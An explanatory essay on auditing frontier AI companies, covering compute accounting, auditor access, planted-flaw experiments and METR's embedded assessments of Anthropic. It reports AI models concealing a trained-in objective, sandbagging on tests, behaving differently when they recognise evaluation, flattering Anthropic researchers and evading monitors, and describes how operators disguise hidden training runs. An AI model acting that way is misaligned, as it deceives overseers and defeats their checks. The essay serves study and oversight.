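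The first step is to turn broad promises into specific controls that an auditor can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To keep it accurate, the company might name two people to monitor it, review its threat model every quarter and hold a meeting after each new release. The auditor then tests a random selection of these controls, checking, for example, whether the quarterly review happened, who attended and what changed as a result.

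Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company means to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a process took place, and interviews and system logs show how it works day to day. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that no number of documents is useful without it. But staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, hold shares that would fall on bad news, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Private interviews and whistleblower protection help. Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had not raised with their managers.

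Brundage and colleagues think an auditor at AAL-2 could report having "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is the set of conditions a model must meet before it is released. Such a finding is firm and useful, but it covers only one release and leaves two larger questions open.

An auditor can check whether a company follows a rule only if the rule is specific enough to break. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause from Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. No auditor could find Anthropic in breach of this clause, because "may" leaves the company free not to consult anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with stated conditions, so that a particular test result obliges the company to consult someone.

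Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a safety framework from the framework's adequacy, which is whether it would keep the risk acceptable if everyone followed it. A company with weak rules can easily pass a compliance review, while one with demanding rules may fail, so customers who look only at the result will reward the company that promised less.

### How the company used its computing power

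An auditor can use job logs and bills to check a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. It is harder to prove that the developer is not secretly training another model, because the auditor would have to account for everything the company did.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a large training run is hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. It proposes accounting for enough of the chips' time that too little remains for a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this *compute accounting*, which means measuring the total compute used and comparing it with the sum of the declared uses.

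Suppose a company's chips provide 100 million hours of work in a quarter, and the auditor can explain 94 million of them. A forbidden training run that needs 20 million hours could not have fit into the remaining 6 million. A company ten times larger with the same 6% gap would have 60 million unexplained hours, enough for three such runs. To rule out a run of that size, larger companies therefore need to account for a larger share of their hours.

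Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies have slowed their work on making AI more capable. Each company would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not hold up against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error around 6%, but nobody has yet tried this on a real company under pressure.

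Two of their main worries are that a company could, without lying outright, run some of its work on computers that the logs do not cover, or label research as safety work when it also makes models more capable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) raises a similar problem with checking cloud providers' allocation logs and billing records, since a customer can split its work among several providers. It proposes that the providers share information.

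An auditor who does not trust the operator's logs could check for AI training by measuring the data centre's power use. During training, chips alternate between heavy computation and a pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked that rhythm with a technique borrowed from sonar. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The operator's most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step by a large amount. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

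Kimpson and colleagues had only simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off their alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from real hardware, taken much closer to the chip. Its monitor learned what permitted work looked like, then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in that work, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning, the monitor may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm.

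Under the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues, an auditor at AAL-3 could state firmly that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". Cryptographic records of training may eventually make the logs harder to fake. Even perfect accounting would show only how much computing power went into a model, not whether the model is safe.

### When a correct finding misleads

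An auditor can do all of these checks correctly and still give a false picture of the company by treating one part as if it represented the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens.

The auditor may examine the developer's safest system. A developer runs many models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools that have wider permissions than the public product. The public chatbot is the easiest to audit and probably the most carefully guarded. A favourable report on it is accurate, but readers may take it as a verdict on the whole company, even though the company uses a riskier model internally with fewer restrictions.

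After an audit, a company can keep the same model but connect it to a new tool, relax a filter or rewrite its standing instructions. Auditors at AAL-2 would compare statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the model they tested. A matching signature does not show that the filters around the model are the same, so someone has to keep monitoring those too.

An auditor who tests only the model can miss dangers that arise when safe parts combine. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but answer it in harmless-looking pieces across several, or do damage as part of a larger program that chains many small steps together. The auditor can also be too harsh, because a model that looks alarming in isolation may pose little risk behind strong controls.

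Finally, a company with a well-protected product may still guard its secrets badly. It can require strong passwords, limit how fast customers send questions and watch for abuse, while leaving the weights on a poorly guarded internal server. An attacker who breaks into that server bypasses the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

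For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, hardware and decision-making. Compute accounting can help auditors find undisclosed models as well as secret training, because a model the company left off its list still has to run on chips. An auditor who finds a large block of unexplained chip hours can ask what was running and who decided not to disclose it.

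## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can ask about unexplained chip hours only if the company hands over the logs that reveal them. The company also decides whether to share most other evidence, and the access it allows varies widely. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days to query the model and gave it five tasks to help judge how far it could speed up AI research. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. METR also did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended.

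### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with *black-box* access, a term from software testing, can only send questions and read the answers, like any customer. That is enough to run a set of tests and try jailbreaks. The auditor may also get higher limits on the number of questions, or access to versions of the model that the public never sees.

*Grey-box* access lets the auditor see some of what happens inside the model. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, then choosing one. An auditor who can see those probabilities can tell a model that almost gave a dangerous answer from one that was never close. The auditor may also get some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs.

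*White-box* access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights. The auditor can calculate how a small change anywhere in the model's input or internal state would affect the answer, and so can search for failures without relying on guesswork. The auditor can also fine-tune the model and, unless something prevents it, copy it. Because companies fear copying most, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an intermediate kind, *de facto white-box* access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot take the weights away. Securing that arrangement is a separate engineering problem.

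The same paper uses the term *outside-the-box* access for the material around the model, such as source code, training data, records of how the company built and deployed the system, and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether the company followed its release rules, and one who has only the records can't test the model directly.

The developer's staff can explain things that nobody wrote down and save the auditor a lot of time. For example, fine-tuning a large model depends on settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months getting right. An auditor who has to rediscover them might fine-tune the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

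### The argument against black-box audits

As of January 2024, when Casper and colleagues were writing, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied, as far as the public knew, on black-box access and a few documents. Some companies preferred to limit access in this way. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google had a point, because source code shows how a model learns but very little of what it has learned, but this doesn't justify withholding the weights, the training data or the company's test results.

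Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to pick the questions they think matter, so their findings depend on what they thought to ask. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding failures that only unusual inputs set off, including those caused by backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

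Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that questioning it cannot. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as conservative and liberal users, ask the same questions, and compare the answers. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is much better evidence against pandering than a few hundred similar answers. If a classifier does succeed, the auditor has learned less, because the model may represent a user's politics without acting on them.

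Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. A refusal might come from the model or from a filter around it, and the auditor may be unable to tell which. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because a language model's explanation of a decision often differs from the process that produced it.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks, even on systems that the public can only query. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models. Auditors also need to be able to fine-tune the model, because training it on a few harmful examples can undo nearly all of its safety training.

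Records let the auditor trace a problem to its cause. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Testing the finished models might have suggested a problem without showing its source. An auditor who has the developer's own test results can spend the available time on whatever the developer did not test.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access. They do not say that black-box tests are worthless.

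*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for those tests and treats black-box access as the minimum for every audit. Documents may describe a system that the company no longer runs, whereas a query produces evidence about the actual system. Auditors can query any kind of model and examine situations that have not yet arisen. The paper also notes that companies resist stronger access because it brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, and that guarantee fails if the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

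### Experiments with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the hidden problems in real models, so it is hard to measure how well auditors find them. Researchers can get around this by planting a problem in a model and testing whether auditors find it.

During training, developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a second program that stands in for human judgement and makes mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented documents describing such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted. The researchers then trained it to conceal this objective.

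Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included attacking the model's behaviour, interpreting its activations and searching the training data.

This is the best-known evidence for deep access, but it rests on the failure of the fourth team, which might have been unlucky or less skilled. The three successful teams could also search data containing the documents that the researchers had used to plant the objective. Auditors may not have that advantage in practice, because an objective that emerged by accident from ordinary training might not be traceable to any such documents.

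*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is less encouraging about deep access. One group of researchers prepared five models, and a second group, the auditors, had limited time to work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two of the five once they were allowed to train the models. Training was effective at restoring the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. Tools that read the models' internals showed promise, but the auditors could not trust the readings because they had trouble interpreting and validating them.

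Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted flaws for *AuditBench*, the largest comparison so far. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use one additional tool at a time. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and a run succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

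With chat alone, the AI auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all black-box:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many different openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
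| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A black-box tool can find behaviour that white-box tools miss. In one case, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the auditor had a model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

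The results undermine the assumption that an audit with deeper access is automatically better, but they do not refute Casper and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their auditor the training data or let it fine-tune the models, and two of the black-box tools need more control over the model's input than a normal chat window provides. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor used its tools poorly. It sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, or followed a misleading signal when ordinary questions would have found the behaviour. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same access.

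They also show how little a clean audit may prove. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds the behaviour 58% of the time, the chance that a model with a clean report still has one is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest group, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, the same calculation gives 8%, little better than the auditor's starting 10%. Even these figures are optimistic, since a real auditor cannot submit ten guesses and count only the best one. But all the main results come from variants of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with deliberately planted behaviours, so auditors of other models might do better or worse.

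### When a model recognises the test

Test awareness became a public problem for evaluators in 2025, when Anthropic and two outside organisations reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). The model responded, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," to researchers during one rather clumsy test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had said it was being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Declining was probably the right decision, but it left people outside the company without an independent finding from that evaluator about the model's alignment.

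The same paper examined the internals of six models and found that all of them distinguish test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier reading the activations would identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of the test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway.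 It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. That would explain some of the disagreement, because a study of one ability may reveal little about the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

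A model that detects it is being tested can look safer or more dangerous to an auditor than it really is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that such a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because a simulated action has no real consequences. A model that deletes a pretend company's files might never delete a real company's files.

Counting how often a model mentions the test is becoming less useful. Zhong and colleagues found that these mentions, like mentions of the user, have become rare in Claude models, falling from 7.7% of reasoning traces in Opus 4.5 to under 3% in the latest versions. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning might conclude that newer models are less aware of being tested, when they may only be less likely to mention it.

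Access to a model's internals may help an auditor find out how it behaves when it isn't being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor with only black-box access could not make that adjustment. But the researchers knew what they were trying to remove because they had trained it in themselves, and an auditor examining a new model would not know this.

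A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect evidence about how it tends to behave, but it does not change an approval email or a log showing that the company skipped a promised test. Auditors assessing the model's behavior therefore have good reason to want several kinds of evidence, including records of ordinary use.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that combine access with the time an auditor spends and the checks it carries out. Their descriptions, cost estimates and readiness forecasts for the levels date from January 2026.

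| Level | Duration | Main access | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect | Readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
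| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
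| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including all weights, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new kinds of deception; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

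Brundage and colleagues give these cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might be, for example, companies whose systems have come within three months of the best at some point in the past year.

When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied on Anthropic's word in roughly the way AAL-1 allows, although it did not present the work as an AAL-1 audit. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, all provided by the company. METR supplemented these with a few tests of its own, but it might well not have caught a mistake in one of Anthropic's scores.

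An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, but still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. The auditor would probably also have to trust the company's figures for computing power, which are hard to check thoroughly. An audit at this level can therefore expose carelessness and selective reporting, but could miss determined fraud.

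AAL-3 no longer depends on the company's unverified claims for anything important, but it does depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes were very high, someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on AAL-3. AAL-4 is meant for such cases and is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties. A hospital choosing software probably does not need AAL-4, but two rival governments checking each other's AI companies might.

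The terms for kinds of access are imprecise. Brundage and colleagues describe access at AAL-1 as black-box, but it includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box access. The two papers differ even though Casper is an author of both. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and do rather than rely on a label such as "black-box".

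Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Fortune (2026) likened AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use, which overstates the access most of those evaluators get.

### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by now, but no auditor appears to have published an audit of a frontier developer at that level. Their forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' intellectual property. AVERI, a think tank Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, had plans for pilot audits when it launched in January. He described the aim of the pilots in *The Launch of AVERI* as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

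Some evaluators have received part of the access they need. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as a whole, which made it less likely to assume that all of a company's systems behave as well as its public product.

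Two METR assessments covered Claude Mythos 5.2 with different levels of access. On 23 September, after querying the model and receiving some information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In October, METR had much deeper access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. When METR published a summary of the September assessment in November, it referred readers to the October one for a broader view based on "much more internal information".

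Even then, according to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what to conclude from it. The assessment also covered only one risk. To reach AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it, METR would have had to examine more of the company's safety practices, including its safeguards and release decisions.

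## What happened when evaluators worked inside AI companies?

Over the year before the October assessment, Anthropic let METR see more and more. METR first checked reports that Anthropic had written about its own models, and its staff later spent months working inside the company.

### Checking Anthropic's own reports

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered an Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and would stay so for future models within stated limits. METR agreed with this assessment. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out.

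METR (2026) did the same in March for a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. Other auditors should copy this practice, because when an auditor reviews only the corrected version, readers don't learn that anything was corrected. METR also lists some evidence of its own: its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests.

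METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it.

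METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Reporting only that METR agreed would have been accurate but would have left out most of its findings.

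The May review also illustrates how an auditor who checks only redactions can miss more important omissions, since a company doesn't need to redact facts it never put in the report. In the updated version, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report. But the report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

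In March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, extended this work from one company to four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed whether the companies' internal AI agents could deliberately cause harm there, and organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

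METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the published report. METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. By METR's account, readers of the published report therefore missed little because of secrecy.

### Company heads ask for embedded evaluators

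On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. He also called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he too supported independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

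Six days later, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

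Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to help large organisations adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Accenture is so large that little of its income depends on Anthropic. But it has a reason to hope that Claude turns out to be safe, because a critical report could make it harder to sell advice on using Claude.

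On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The company said it was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Under the independence standard Anthropic set, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

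Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and desks in its offices. The team's access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions about safety without an Anthropic veto. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both reports can be true, because a company can let an evaluator publish any conclusion while removing the facts that support it.

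METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what METR learns, from public information to information restricted to a closed group within the organization. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can learn inside a frontier developer. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The second question matters because a company whose AI helps build better AI could speed up further with each new model.

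METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic announced the employee-like access only two weeks before the work ended, so the assessment mainly tests the access METR had before then.

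That access was already very deep. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists data on different stages of training and the computing power each used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

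| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how fast it was already improving, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would not require a very large error. If the true earlier rate was about 36% higher than the scores suggest, the recent progress would be only 1.9 / 1.36 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

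Outsiders with only public information could not have made the main estimate as well. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He found that argument hard to sustain once METR added the unreleased models.

METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

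METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon.

All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. A doubling in the rate of progress on benchmarks does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's models are becoming useful twice as fast.

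### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. Under the transparency approach METR set out in October, METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could therefore tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

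METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table, together with descriptions elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. That is much better than an unexplained gap, but METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9, its uncertainty and how it changes with the method, and can decide that 1.4 is more plausible. The finding about bottlenecks is harder to judge because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of them. This is a serious loss, since whether anything will slow the acceleration is probably the most important question for anyone who worries about it, and the public has little more than METR's word on the answer.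 The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

The companies' redactions mattered little in the Frontier Risk Report but a great deal here, most likely because the subjects differ. METR could show that an agent was able to evade its monitors without explaining how the company trained it. But to show why a company is improving faster, METR needed the company's training data, computing budget and forecasts, which are what a competitor would want. Audits of the pace of AI development may therefore always be harder to publish than audits of a model's behaviour.

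Anthropic said the redacted information could accelerate other developers. That explanation is strongest for details of training methods and much weaker for a general statement that a particular kind of bottleneck does or does not exist, although a rival could use even that to decide where to invest. Since METR saw the full text, it could have told readers which redactions it considered necessary, as it did for the 2025 sabotage report. That would show whether the company had cut more than it needed to, though readers still could not see the evidence.

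### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

METR also published a review that day of what Anthropic had said about AI research in its August risk report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

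The private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private text that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-times speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

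Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its speed. Privately, the company thought it might already have doubled it. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It is hard to see how a rival or a criminal could have used the missing sentence, so this omission is much harder to justify than the ones about training.

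The wording matters because Anthropic's policy uses a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research as an early warning, and METR thought the July models might already have crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, was less cautious. After reading it, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

METR could suspect this and still agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high, so it should be triggered while the risk is still low. But it matters who decides whether it has been triggered. In August Anthropic made that decision using evidence the public could not see, and the public learned of METR's doubts almost three months later.

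### How far readers can trust the findings

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times, which is good evidence that it can disagree with the company and keep its access. In its May review, METR found faults in Anthropic's reasoning, and in its November review, it said that a public report had understated something important. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about both.

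The finding of faster progress is weaker evidence of independence. METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to go public. A company that improves its products twice as fast as a year earlier may alarm people who worry about safety, but it may also attract investors, so Anthropic had less reason to suppress this finding than one showing that its safeguards did not work. The criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test of independence, because a misleading risk report would not make the company more attractive to investors.

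METR also appears to have followed the evidence rather than its expectations. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR disclosed disagreements among its own staff, so readers who can't see the evidence at least know that people who saw it disagreed. Brinsa notes that most of those who worked on the assessment, though not all, judged the rate to have roughly doubled.

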